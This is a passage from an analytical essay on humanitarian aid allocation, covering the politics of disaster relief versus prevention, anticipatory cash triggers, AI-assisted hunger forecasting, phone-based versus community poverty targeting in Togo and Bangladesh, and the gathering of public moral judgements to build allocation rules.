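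When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the county's vote. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, won no detectable gain in votes, although they estimate that each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

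The $15 figure is an average across projects the government chose to fund, so the next project might return less. It also measures damage to American property and crops, which makes it a poor guide to the value of preventing hunger in Somalia.

Healy and Malhotra found little support for the obvious explanation, that voters are impatient. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and not collective relief, such as money for clearing debris. Voters may therefore care more about receiving help themselves than about whether it comes before or after a disaster. If so, giving households cash before a flood might also win votes, but the study's estimate for such payments is too imprecise to tell.

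In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short challenged the idea that voters prefer disaster relief to prevention. In 2021, they surveyed 2,932 American adults, reminding them that more spending might mean higher taxes before asking which kind of spending the government should prioritise. Sixty-nine per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. Prevention remained more popular after respondents read arguments for both sides, and majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also preferred it.

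People can favour prevention in a survey without having to pay for it. But Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures, so the support is probably sincere. They suggest that voters fail to reward politicians for prevention because they seldom hear about it, and this would reconcile the two studies. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention.

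Both studies concern Americans voting on protection for Americans. Politicians have a weaker incentive to provide foreign aid, early or late, because the people in the drying region cannot vote in the donor country.

### Somalia in 2011

*The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) describes how warnings about Somalia failed to bring money in time. Forecasters issued increasingly dire warnings for 11 months before the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011, but most of the international response began only after the declaration. Nearly 260,000 people died, half of them children under five, and according to the UN, the delay contributed to the death toll.

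A famine declaration comes too late to be a good trigger for aid. Under the international scale that aid agencies use, an area is in famine when at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of children are acutely malnourished and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. By the time analysts can confirm all three conditions, many people whom early aid could have saved have already died.

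Slow funding was one of several causes. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and had forced out many aid agencies, and charities feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism law if their supplies reached the group. More money in late 2010 would mainly have helped people whom agencies could reach. Better forecasting would have helped least, because the existing forecasts were already accurate.

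### From a forecast to a payment

*Anticipatory action* is meant to prevent this kind of delay by settling the argument about money before the warning arrives. Agencies use it for sudden hazards, such as typhoons in the Philippines, as well as for drought. A typical programme has four parts:

1. *Forecast.* The agency chooses a prediction that is closely related to the harm, such as seasonal rainfall or the height of a river, and checks how well it would have predicted past disasters.
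2. *Trigger.* The agency and its donor agree on a threshold, such as a 40 per cent chance of severe drought, and on how far ahead the forecast must look.
3. *Money.* The donor commits funds that the agency can spend as soon as the forecast crosses the threshold, without a new appeal.
4. *Delivery.* The agency registers households and arranges payment in advance, so that cash arrives while people can still use it to prepare.

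Families can then buy food before prices rise, move away from a river or avoid selling the animals they depend on. People did this long before aid agencies existed. Labeille and Kirby cite research on herders in Kenya's drylands who predict droughts and floods from animal behaviour, flowering plants and clouds. Their options for responding to a warning depend on what they own.

To set the trigger, the agency needs to know when acting early is worth the cost. Let *p* be the probability of the drought, *C* the cost of early help and *L* the loss that early help would prevent and later relief would not. Let *D* be the total loss, including the cost of relief, if the drought comes and help arrives late. Waiting then costs *pD* on average. Acting early costs *C* + *p*(*D* − *L*), which is the lower of the two when

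*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

Under what meteorologists call the cost-loss rule, the agency should act when the probability of the shock, multiplied by the loss averted, exceeds the cost of acting. The discount rate hardly matters, because the loss would come only months after the payment.

If early help for one district costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of losses in a drought, the agency should act whenever the chance of drought is above one-third. Over 100 seasons, forecasters might give a 90 per cent chance of drought 10 times, 40 per cent 20 times, 20 per cent 30 times and 5 per cent 40 times. If the forecasts are accurate, these groups would contain 9, 8, 6 and 2 droughts, or 25 in all.

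| Agency acts when the chance of drought is at least | Times it acts | Droughts it acts on | False alarms | Droughts it misses | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 16 | $17 million |
| 40% | 30 | 17 | 13 | 8 | **$21 million** |
| 20% | 60 | 23 | 37 | 2 | $9 million |
| 5% (every season) | 100 | 25 | 75 | 0 | −$25 million |

The 40 per cent trigger gives the best result, although 13 of its 30 payouts are false alarms. A donor who counts each false alarm as a failure would prefer the 90 per cent trigger, which produces only one false alarm but misses 16 of the 25 droughts.

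### Who bears the errors

The calculation depends on *L*, which forecasters cannot supply. *L* includes the price of livestock and grain, but also hunger, illness and death, which someone has to convert into money. With the same weather and forecasts, if the managers value the losses prevented at $6 million rather than $3 million, the 20 per cent trigger becomes the best, with a net benefit of $78 million compared with $72 million for the 40 per cent trigger.

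Lowering the trigger from 40 to 20 per cent catches six more droughts and causes 24 more false alarms, so managers who make this change accept four more false alarms for each extra drought they catch. The two mistakes harm different people. When the agency misses a drought, the district's families go hungry or sell their animals. When it acts on a false alarm, it harms whoever would otherwise have received the money, and perhaps the staff who have to explain the mistake to the donor. A donor that sets the trigger alone will notice false alarms more easily than misses, because the families who went without help do not appear in its accounts.

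False alarms are also less wasteful if the help is cash, because a poor family can use the money even in a year without a drought, whereas emergency animal feed can rot in storage. If $1 million in cash does $500,000 worth of good in an ordinary season, the 20 and 40 per cent triggers tie at $27.5 million, and if it does more, the lower trigger is better.

A shortage of money has the opposite effect. The cost-loss rule counts each dollar spent as a cost of one dollar, but an agency with too little money has to compare early help with the best alternative use of that money. If each dollar of flood relief prevents $1.50 of losses, spending $1 million on the drought means giving up $1.5 million of benefit elsewhere. The agency should then act only when the chance of drought exceeds one-half, which means acting only on the 90 per cent forecasts. Budget cuts can therefore make an agency wait for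 more certainty about slow crises even if it follows the rule perfectly and has no bias towards sudden ones.

### What early cash has achieved

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid charity, built a programme of this kind in Turkana, a dry county in northern Kenya. According to Labeille and Kirby, an eight-person team spent six months assessing needs, registering 1,300 households and watching government forecasts for signs of drought or flood. The forecasts never reached the threshold and no disaster came, so no household received cash. The programme cost roughly $112,000, or about $86 per registered household.

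The trigger correctly stayed unmet, so this was not a false alarm. The $112,000 was the cost of being ready, which the cost-loss rule leaves out. In the invented district, the 40 per cent trigger gains an average of $210,000 a season, so it would still be worthwhile if being ready cost as much as it did in Turkana. The 20 per cent trigger would not be, because it gains only $90,000. A programme can reduce this cost by reusing its lists, although they go out of date as families move. Labeille and Kirby also describe leaner designs in which the agency starts investing only after a long-range forecast shows a likely hazard.

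Bangladesh provides some of the best-known evidence on programmes that did pay out. In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP) sent about $53 each to 23,434 households along the Jamuna River when forecasts showed severe flooding. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Ashley Pople and colleagues, 2021) found that recipients were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that received nothing. Three months later, they were still eating better. WFP did not choose the recipients at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The main comparison is also between cash and no cash, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from paying early.

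The IRC's trial in north-east Nigeria tested timing more directly by comparing families who received cash before flooding with families who received it afterwards. The IRC reported that families paid early took more precautions before the flooding. Labeille and Kirby cite the trial as evidence that early cash lets people buy what they need before prices rise. Taking precautions is a good sign, but a donor would also want to know whether those families were less hungry six months later.

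Acting early may also save agencies money. A rapid evidence review by the Start Network, a group of aid charities, found that early action can be cheaper than reactive aid because agencies buy and move supplies before prices jump and roads close. WFP claims in a press release that every dollar it invests in anticipatory action saves at least seven, but it cites no study there for the figure. Seven dollars is hard to believe as a minimum for any single programme, since one like Turkana's saves nothing in a season when its trigger is not met.

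The Bangladesh and Nigeria studies both concern floods. Floods are forecast days or weeks ahead, when the water is already on its way, and the damage follows quickly. In a drought, months can pass between poor rains and hunger, and meanwhile food prices, fighting or a good harvest elsewhere can change the outcome. The results are therefore weaker evidence for early action on slow-onset crises, where a long warning leaves the most time to help.

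Donors have put little money into either kind. Labeille and Kirby, citing figures from the humanitarian research network ALNAP, report that less than half a per cent of humanitarian funding is anticipatory. In 2024 a group of donors and aid agencies called on donors to aim for at least 5 per cent, but most donors have not met that goal.

### HungerMap Live

WFP released a new version of its hunger-monitoring platform, HungerMap Live, in April 2026. The original version, from 2020, used AI to estimate current hunger in places without recent surveys, but its ability to predict future crises was limited, according to UN News. The new version covers more than 50 countries and combines official hunger classifications, data on climate, markets, farming and the economy, and the work of more than 300 WFP analysts. It also shows where diets lack vitamins and minerals, which a count of hungry people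 would not show.

With support from Google, WFP added AI-assisted forecasts of food needs for 16 "hunger hotspots". WFP describes these as countries whose people are already struggling with catastrophic hunger, so the forecasts can show where severe hunger is getting worse but are less useful for countries where hunger is only beginning to rise.

WFP did not state in its announcement how many months ahead it forecasts or how often its forecasts have been right. Without both facts, nobody outside the agency can fill in a table like the one above or judge where to set a trigger. Giulia Martini and colleagues tested the method behind the older estimates in *Machine learning can guide food security efforts when primary data are not available* (2022). They reported that their models explained up to 81 per cent of the variation in how many people had too little to eat. But they were estimating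 current hunger, which is easier than predicting that a district will get worse next season, because much of the variation is between places that are usually hungry and places that usually are not.

The platform also depends on surveys that donors have stopped funding. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) reports that WFP's household interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025. FEWS NET, the American famine early-warning service, was offline from January to June 2025. A global report on food crises selected 65 countries and territories for analysis, but 18 of them had no usable data on acute hunger. The World Bank's analysts warn that even a sophisticated algorithm cannot make up for not knowing whether conditions are changing.

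WFP's main example of the platform in use is Burhakaba, a district about 180 kilometres north-west of Mogadishu. UN News reports that WFP staff used the platform to identify the district's urgent need, then gave food assistance to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, who leads WFP's analysis in Somalia, said the agency knew about the danger before malnutrition led to displacement or death. However, the same report describes medical centres full of dangerously malnourished children, so although the help may have come earlier than it otherwise would have, it came after the crisis had begun. WFP has not published a comparison with what its staff would have done without the platform, and Renk said the platform cannot replace assessments on the ground.

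### Reordering a smaller budget

Moving Burhakaba up the list did not give WFP more food to distribute. The agency would have needed another $192 million for the period to January 2027 to reach everyone in Somalia who required food. Renk said the platform helps staff prioritise with stronger evidence but does not make the shortage acceptable.

Better priorities can still save lives with the same budget if staff would otherwise have sent the food to a district where fewer people were at risk. Ranking families by forecast hunger can also identify some whom staff would miss if they ranked by present severity. But when money is short, a family already in extreme need may lose its place to one that is forecast to be worse off in three months. If the forecast is wrong, WFP will have withheld food from people who were certainly hungry.

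Forecasts can do more when money has been set aside to act on them. In February 2026 Somalia activated its National Preparedness Plan for the first time, partly on the basis of regular monitoring reports. According to the World Bank, the activation released $50 million for early response from a fund the bank keeps for crises, alongside a $35 million grant from the bank and €63 million from the European Union. The warnings in 2011 were not linked to such a fund. The money did not prevent the shortage that WFP described in August, and it is too early to say how many people it protected.

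Whether the $50 million was extra help for Somalia depends on what the crisis fund would otherwise have paid for. The managers of a reserve have to turn down some present emergencies to keep money for later ones, so they face the fund's choice between flood and drought each time they decide how much to hold back. WFP's case is simpler because, with a fixed amount of food, every district that moves up the list pushes another down. The published account of Burhakaba omits the name of the district that went without.

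## Central models and local judgement of who is poor

Once an agency has sent aid to a district, it still has to choose between families. Governments in rich countries can check incomes against tax records. In poor countries most people farm or work informally, and no office knows what they earn. Agencies there mostly rely on one of three methods:

- A *proxy means test* is a formula that estimates a household's poverty from facts an interviewer can check, such as its roof, its land and its number of children. Governments from Indonesia to Jordan use such formulas.
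- In *community-based targeting*, residents meet and decide together which households are poorest.
- In *phone-based targeting*, a machine-learning model estimates how poor people are from records of how they use their phones.

Proxy means tests and phone models apply one central rule to everyone. A community meeting lets residents apply their own idea of poverty, which may differ from the one the rule is based on.

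### From call records to payments

A phone-based programme works in five steps:

1. Interviewers ask a sample of households what they consume or own.
2. Phone companies supply records of those households' calls, texts, data use and top-ups. Software turns the records into *features*, which are summary figures such as how many different people someone calls.
3. A model learns which combinations of features go with low consumption. Researchers in Togo and Bangladesh used *gradient boosting*, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left.
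4. The model estimates the consumption of every subscriber, including the great majority whom nobody interviewed.
5. The programme ranks people by that estimate and pays the poorest until the money runs out.

Each feature predicts consumption weakly. In Bangladesh the model used 1,578 features, and the most informative, the average top-up, had a correlation of only 0.19 with consumption, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

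### Togo's Novissi programme

In April 2020 Togo's government launched Novissi, a program that sent about $20 a month by phone to people who had lost work in the pandemic lockdown. It first paid informal workers around the capital, whom officials identified from the voter roll. The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, with money from GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash. But officials had no register of household wealth and no time to build one.

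In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method they designed with the government instead. It used wealth estimates from satellite images to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. It then used phone data to identify the poorest people in those cantons, with a model the researchers trained on a survey of 8,915 subscribers. The programme had enough money for 29 per cent of those who registered.

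The researchers judged each method mainly by its *exclusion error*, the share of poor people it leaves out. They defined "poor" as the poorest 29 per cent because the programme could pay that share of people, so each poor person a method missed meant a payment to someone less poor. They ran separate tests for the 100 cantons and for a hypothetical nationwide programme.

| Method | Exclusion error in the 100 poorest cantons | Exclusion error nationwide |
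|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Proxy means test | – | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

According to the study's summary, the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with the geographic options the government had considered. These are relative reductions, from 52 to 50 per cent at the low end and from 67 to 53 per cent at the high end. Errors were also, according to the summary, 9 to 35 per cent higher than under methods that need a full social registry. This range comes from comparing the phone model's nationwide error rate of 50 per cent with 46 per cent for an index of household assets and 37 per cent for the proxy means test. The government could not have used either of these methods because Togo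 had no such registry.

The larger gain rests on weaker evidence. Interviewers could not measure consumption in a phone survey, so in the 100 cantons the researchers defined the "truly" poor by a proxy means test. That formula explains about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption nationally, and a version built for rural areas explains 17 per cent. The rural result therefore shows how well one estimate of poverty agrees with another. In the nationwide test, which used measured consumption, the phone model beat the canton map by two percentage points and did slightly worse than paying farm workers first.

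In both tests, the phone model missed about half of the poor people it should have found, and the tests covered only people with active phones. In rural Togo, 33 per cent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of men. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but this finding does not cover women without phones. People also had to hold a voter card, hear about Novissi and register by phone. Around 40 per cent of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72 per cent of attempts succeeded, after an average of four tries.

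The best argument for the phone model in 2020 was speed. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* reports that the rural expansion enrolled more than 138,500 people and that recipients' food security and mental health improved. In a 2025 pilot in Malawi, digital targeting cut the time needed to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half. Several of the method's developers belong to J-PAL, a research network, so the network has an interest in the method's success. J-PAL advises using phone data alongside traditional methods when there is time for both.

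A programme that starts quickly still needs new surveys. When the Togo researchers used a model and phone records that were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were actually poor fell by 10 to 14 per cent, a loss nearly as large as the gain over geographic targeting.

### The three methods compared in Bangladesh

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares a phone-based model with community rankings, which the researchers in Togo did not have. The study took place in Cox's Bazar, a district of southern Bangladesh that hosts large numbers of Rohingya refugees. Enumerators listed about 106,000 households there and surveyed the consumption of 5,006 in detail. GiveDirectly then sent about $300 each to 22,000 households that the phone-based model had ranked as poorest.

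The researchers also organised community meetings in 180 neighbourhoods, following a procedure that BRAC, a large Bangladeshi aid organisation, uses. At each meeting, 12 to 25 residents, including women, farmers, labourers and students, drew a map of their neighbourhood. They made a card for each household and arranged the cards along a string from poorest to richest. They knew that the poorest fifth would receive a payment worth about $9.

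For the proxy means test, the researchers fitted a formula to 45 facts about each household. They trained both the formula and the phone model on three-quarters of the surveyed households and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 100 random divisions. The target was the 21 per cent of households with the lowest consumption per person.

| Method | Exclusion error across the whole area | Exclusion error within each neighbourhood | Cost of screening one more household |
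|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 48% | 57% | $1.25 |
| Phone model | 68% | 72% | About zero |
| Community meeting | 74% | 74% | $2.33 |
| Random choice | 79% | 79% | – |

The proxy means test was clearly the most accurate. If these rates held across the programme, about 7,000 of the 22,000 recipients were among the poorest 21 per cent. With the proxy means test, about 11,400 would have been. The phone model did much worse than in Togo, partly because people in a small area differ less in wealth and partly because this evaluation included households without usable phone records, which the model ranked last.

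Comparing households across the whole area puts the community meetings at a disadvantage. Residents ranked households only within their own neighbourhood, so they could not know whether a family in the middle of their ranking was poorer than the poorest family elsewhere. The test was therefore repeated within neighbourhoods. The phone model still outperformed the meetings, but by only two percentage points.

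Exclusion error also counts every missed family equally, whether the family is starving or just below the cut-off. When the researchers checked how badly each method erred, they found the same order, with the proxy means test reaching the poorest households and the meetings reaching the least poor.

### When a cheaper list is better

Money spent on finding poor people reduces what a programme can pay them. Aiken and colleagues compared the methods for an imagined programme in Bangladesh with $5 million to spend and 100,000 households to screen. Screening would cost $177,900 with the proxy means test and $46,600 with the phone model, including the detailed consumption survey that both methods need. Each of 21,000 recipients would get $229 under the proxy means test or $236 under the phone model.

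To decide whether the extra $7 made up for the lower accuracy, the researchers needed a value for a dollar in the hands of families at different levels of poverty. They measured the welfare of a household that consumes *c* as

*U* = *c*^(1 − σ)/(1 − σ), with σ = 3,

and added it up over all households. The σ plays the same part as η in the formula for discount rates, so here a family that consumes half as much as another gets eight times as much good from the same dollar. A lower σ would make targeting errors matter less, and a higher one would make them matter more.

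By this measure, the proxy means test in Bangladesh achieved 58.5 per cent of the welfare gain that perfect, costless targeting would bring, compared with 45.1 per cent for the phone model, 38.8 for the community meetings and 32.6 for random choice. Its accuracy there justified its cost. In Togo, where the researchers assumed that a proxy means test would cost $4 per household and the phone model was more accurate, the phone model achieved 68.1 per cent and the proxy means test 65.7.

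The result depends mostly on the budget per household screened. Bangladesh has 41 million households, so screening all of them at $1.25 each would cost about $51 million. The government's large cash programmes have budgets of $10 million to $300 million, so a national proxy means test would cost more than the entire budget of the smallest programme.

Using costs of $4 per household, Aiken and colleagues estimate that the phone model is the better choice when the budget per household screened is below $15, based on the Bangladesh data, or below $51, based on the Togo data. Of the 95 countries whose cash-assistance budgets they examined, ten had budgets below $15 and another 19 between $15 and $51. These 29 countries are the "up to 30%" for which they say phone-based targeting would be best.

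The ten countries are a much firmer result than the 19. The $51 threshold comes from Togolese data that left out everyone without a matched phone, which makes the phone model look better than it is. The estimate also assumes a single round of payments, whereas governments usually keep a list for several years. That spreads the cost of a proxy means test, although the list becomes less accurate as families' circumstances change. Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that such a test loses nine percentage points of accuracy for each year its data are out of date.

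### Poor by whose definition

All these scores use consumption per person as the true measure of who is poor. This measure lets researchers compare households in different villages and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their neighbours. But like any definition of need, it favours some families over others.

Suppose a widow living alone consumes $4.50 a day, while a couple with four small children consume $24 between them, or $4 each. The cut-off in Bangladesh was $4.03 per person, adjusted for local prices, so the family counts as poor and the widow does not. But children eat less than adults, and six people can share a roof and a stove. A common scale used by the OECD counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each young child as 0.3. On that scale, the family has the needs of 2.7 adults and consumes $8.89 per adult, almost twice as much as the widow.

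Aiken and colleagues repeated their test with this scale, and each method's error rate barely changed. The choice of scale therefore has little effect on the average scores, although it may greatly affect a particular widow's place in the ranking.

Community meetings in Bangladesh were more likely than the central methods to choose households headed by widows or widowers, even after the researchers adjusted for consumption and other characteristics. Neighbours who rated one another privately showed the same tendency. The evidence comes from 1,252 households and is barely statistically significant, but researchers in Indonesia have found a similar pattern.

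In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) compared a proxy means test, community ranking and a hybrid of the two in 640 Indonesian villages. They assigned the methods at random, so differences between villages should not explain the results. They defined poverty as consumption below $2 a day per person, adjusted for local prices. By that measure, community ranking and the hybrid were somewhat less accurate than the proxy means test, but the difference was too small to affect poverty much under a typical programme.

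Alatas and colleagues concluded that villagers were applying a different concept of poverty. In the working-paper version (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues 2010), they reported that the community lists matched villagers' private rankings of one another and their assessments of themselves better than they matched consumption. This suggests that villagers broadly agreed on what they were measuring. If they had just been bad at guessing consumption, there would be less reason to expect the lists to match their assessments of themselves.

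Current consumption can be too narrow a measure of poverty. A widow may be eating adequately this month because her brother is lending her money, and her neighbours may know that he is about to stop. A consumption survey would not record that risk. But neighbours may also favour people they consider respectable, or know little about a family that keeps to itself. When a meeting ranks households differently from a consumption survey, the difference can reflect knowledge, values, prejudice or error, and an accuracy score based on consumption does not distinguish between them.

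The Bangladesh study offers a partial test. The researchers asked households how well off they were compared with others in their village, then used the answers instead of consumption as the benchmark.

| Method | Correlation with consumption ranking | Correlation with people's own view of their position |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 0.32 | 0.63 |
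| Phone model | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Community meeting | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Private ratings outperform the proxy means test on the new measure. Part of this improvement is circular, because each household's average rating included its rating of itself. The community meetings barely improve, so a different concept of poverty cannot be the whole reason they did badly in Bangladesh. The preference for widows doesn't explain their poor results either, since the private ratings shared that preference and still tracked consumption more closely. Some of what neighbours knew seems to have been lost when they had to agree on a ranking in public.

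### Satisfaction with the result

Villagers in Indonesia were more satisfied with the process and the final lists when the community had chosen who was on them. In Bangladesh, 58 per cent of the 1,100 households in a later survey were satisfied with the community method and 32 per cent with the phone model. For the community method, 79 per cent said the selection was fair, compared with 45 per cent for the phone model.

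The Bangladesh figures are hard to interpret. The phone programme gave out $300 and the community programme $9, so people left out of the phone programme missed far more money. People had also attended meetings about one method and heard almost nothing about how the other worked, and recipients tended to prefer whichever method had paid them. The Indonesian result is stronger because the researchers assigned methods at random, but it may not apply everywhere. *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (2021), by Patrick Premand and Pascale Schnitzer, reports a similar experiment in Niger, where people were more likely to see the proxy means test as legitimate.

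Satisfaction matters in practice because neighbours who resent a list may pressure recipients to share the money or turn against officials. It is weaker evidence that the right people got help, since a village could be content with a list that leaves out a family nobody likes.

### Whether local leaders take the money

The usual objection to local selection is *elite capture*, in which leaders steer aid to themselves, their relatives and their supporters. Alatas and colleagues tested for this in Indonesian villages that chose their own recipients, inviting only local leaders to the meeting in some villages and everyone in others. They found that the leaders' lists were no less accurate than those from the open meetings, and concluded that elite capture does not explain why community ranking did slightly worse than the formula.

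The payments in that experiment were tiny, which gave leaders little reason to cheat. *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2019), a later paper by several of the same researchers, looked at larger Indonesian programmes. Relatives of formal leaders were more likely to receive some benefits. But the researchers estimated that ending this favouritism would increase the programmes' welfare gains by less than 1 per cent, because the relatives were a small group and not much richer than everyone else.

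In *Decentralization and Efficiency of Subsidy Targeting* (2020), Pia Basurto, Pascaline Dupas and Jonathan Robinson found that village chiefs in Malawi favoured their kin when handing out subsidies, but that this did little damage to targeting overall. In Niger, Premand and Schnitzer found some manipulation of community lists, but less when the lists of several committees from the same village were compared. The Bangladesh study found no sign that the meetings systematically excluded ethnic minorities or socially isolated households.

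Local selection could produce much worse lists where a chief has armed supporters, or where a recent conflict has divided the village, than it did in the Indonesian meetings, which researchers attended. But central formulas can be manipulated too. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, found that after local officials in Colombia learned how the government calculated its poverty score, a suspiciously large number of households began to score just below the cut-off. A phone model is harder for officials to manipulate because few people understand it, which also makes it harder for a family to argue that its score is wrong.

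### Local justice

Perhaps no single standard is right for every programme. The political theorist Jon Elster used the term *local justice*, in a 1992 book of that name, for the principles that institutions such as hospitals, draft boards and universities follow when they share out scarce goods and burdens. These principles vary between institutions and include need, merit, waiting time and lotteries. A principle that is fair for allocating kidneys may be unfair for university places, so knowing the right general theory of justice would not settle how a particular institution should choose.

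In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2022) applies Elster's idea to algorithms. Computer scientists often take their goals from economics, such as maximising total welfare or helping the worst-off. Das argues that they should also study the principles institutions have developed in practice, and he describes three that depend on people's welfare. Suppose a grant would raise family A's welfare from 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale, family B's from 3 to 7 and family C's from 6 to 8.

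- Giving to those in *greatest need* selects A. Many homelessness services work this way.
- Giving where it produces the *greatest improvement* selects B, as in battlefield medicine.
- Giving to those who will be *best off afterwards* selects C, as when a selective school admits children who are already excelling.

Anyone who uses a model that ranks families by predicted consumption has already chosen the principle of greatest need. Identifying B would require a model that predicts what each family would do with the money. Basurto and colleagues found that chiefs in Malawi, when allocating farm subsidies, favoured households that would get more out of the fertiliser, so the chiefs seem to have used something like B's principle. Some of their choices were mistakes if the aim was to reach the poorest households, but the country may have grown more food as a result.

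Designers of such systems seldom discuss this choice. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers on algorithms that allocate things like hospital care, organs and disaster relief. Only about a third considered ethical issues when choosing the algorithm's goal. Most of the papers were about healthcare, and only two were about welfare payments, one of them the Togo study. Some engineers may have settled the ethics with a hospital or ministry without writing about it.

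Elster observes that institutions differ, but this does not mean that each of them is right. Das gives the example of a Seattle committee that decided who would receive scarce kidney dialysis in the 1960s. Its members relied heavily on judgements of "social worth", which reflected their own values and favoured people of higher economic status. Das also warns that decisions which each seem fair locally can add up to an injustice. If every village meeting ranks families from the same minority as slightly better off than they are, that minority will do badly across the whole country, even though no single meeting's error will look serious.

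An agency could use a central model to divide the money between neighbourhoods and then let residents choose the families, perhaps after a public discussion of whether need or improvement should count for more. Aiken and colleagues found that combining community rankings with a proxy means test did not improve accuracy in Bangladesh, but they measured accuracy against consumption, so the result does not reflect anything else residents valued. Residents could not divide the money between neighbourhoods themselves, because people meeting in one neighbourhood have no way of knowing that the next is poorer. In Bangladesh, each meeting had payments for the poorest fifth of its own neighbourhood's households, however rich or poor the neighbourhood was.

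## How public judgement is collected and built into systems

People at a village meeting can rank families they know, but a rule for one or more countries has to draw on people who will never meet. Researchers and AI companies have tried to build such rules by asking a sample of people to judge particular cases, then using the answers to make software for judging new ones.

### From a sample to a rule

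Most of these projects go through five steps, and some people's views can drop out at each.

| Step | Whose views drop out | What the organisers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit people | People without internet access, spare time or a language the organisers use | Those who answer think like those who don't |
| Pose choices | People who find the questions confusing or reject all the options | Judgements about invented cases carry over to real ones |
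| Fit a model of each person or group | People whose reasons the model has no way to express | Each person weighs the same facts in much the same way every time |
| Combine the models | Small groups with unusual views | The chosen rule gives everyone a fair share of influence |
| Deploy the result | Anyone whose proposal the operator turns down | The operator will follow what people said |

Software fits a model to a person by looking for the weights on the options' features that make their recorded choices most probable. If a woman usually chooses to help the poorer of two families even when it lives further away, her model will put a large weight on poverty and a small one on distance. The model can then be used to predict her choices in cases she never saw. Those predictions will be wrong if she based her recorded choices on something the descriptions left out, such as which family had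 received help last month.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such choices concerns self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions by website visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in features such as age, sex, size and whether they were crossing legally. On average, people preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

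Countries fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes many Asian countries, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. This analysis covered only the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, so it left out more than 100 places.

The respondents chose to take part, and many were young, male and university-educated, so even very precise averages from forty million decisions may not represent their countries. The website also offered no way to treat both groups alike. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a 2020 study, most people chose it. Some of the preferences in the original data may therefore come from a question that forced people to discriminate.

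In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a model to each of about 1.3 million Moral Machine respondents, then averaged the models to predict the outcome of a vote among all of them. This showed that the calculation was feasible at that scale, though no carmaker had agreed to follow the result.

### WeBuildAI and the food charity

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried the same idea with people who knew the decision first-hand. *WeBuildAI* (2019) describes their work with 412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh charity whose stakeholders' choices Wojtowicz and colleagues later used to test limits on harm. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. A dispatcher picks an organisation for each donation, and the closest one may not serve the poorest people.

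The participants were a small group of staff, donors, volunteers and people from recipient organisations. Each compared pairs of possible recipients, and software fitted a model to their answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then keep whichever of the two they thought represented them better. Most kept the fitted model.

For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings into a list of recommendations for the dispatcher. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. They gave the staff the largest share, close to half, and the donors the smallest.

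Lee and colleagues then simulated the combined rule on past donations. It would have sent food to poorer areas than the dispatchers had, without lengthening the average drive. Because this was a simulation, it is not evidence that anyone ate better. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists WeBuildAI among eight participatory projects and describes it as a prototype.

WeBuildAI came closer than the Moral Machine to asking the people affected, but mostly reached them through organisations. A pantry manager may know her clients well and still prefer large, regular deliveries that suit her storeroom.

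### Anthropic's public constitution

A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of stakeholders, so developers have surveyed the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a *constitution*, a list of written principles for choosing between possible answers. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to help write a new one.

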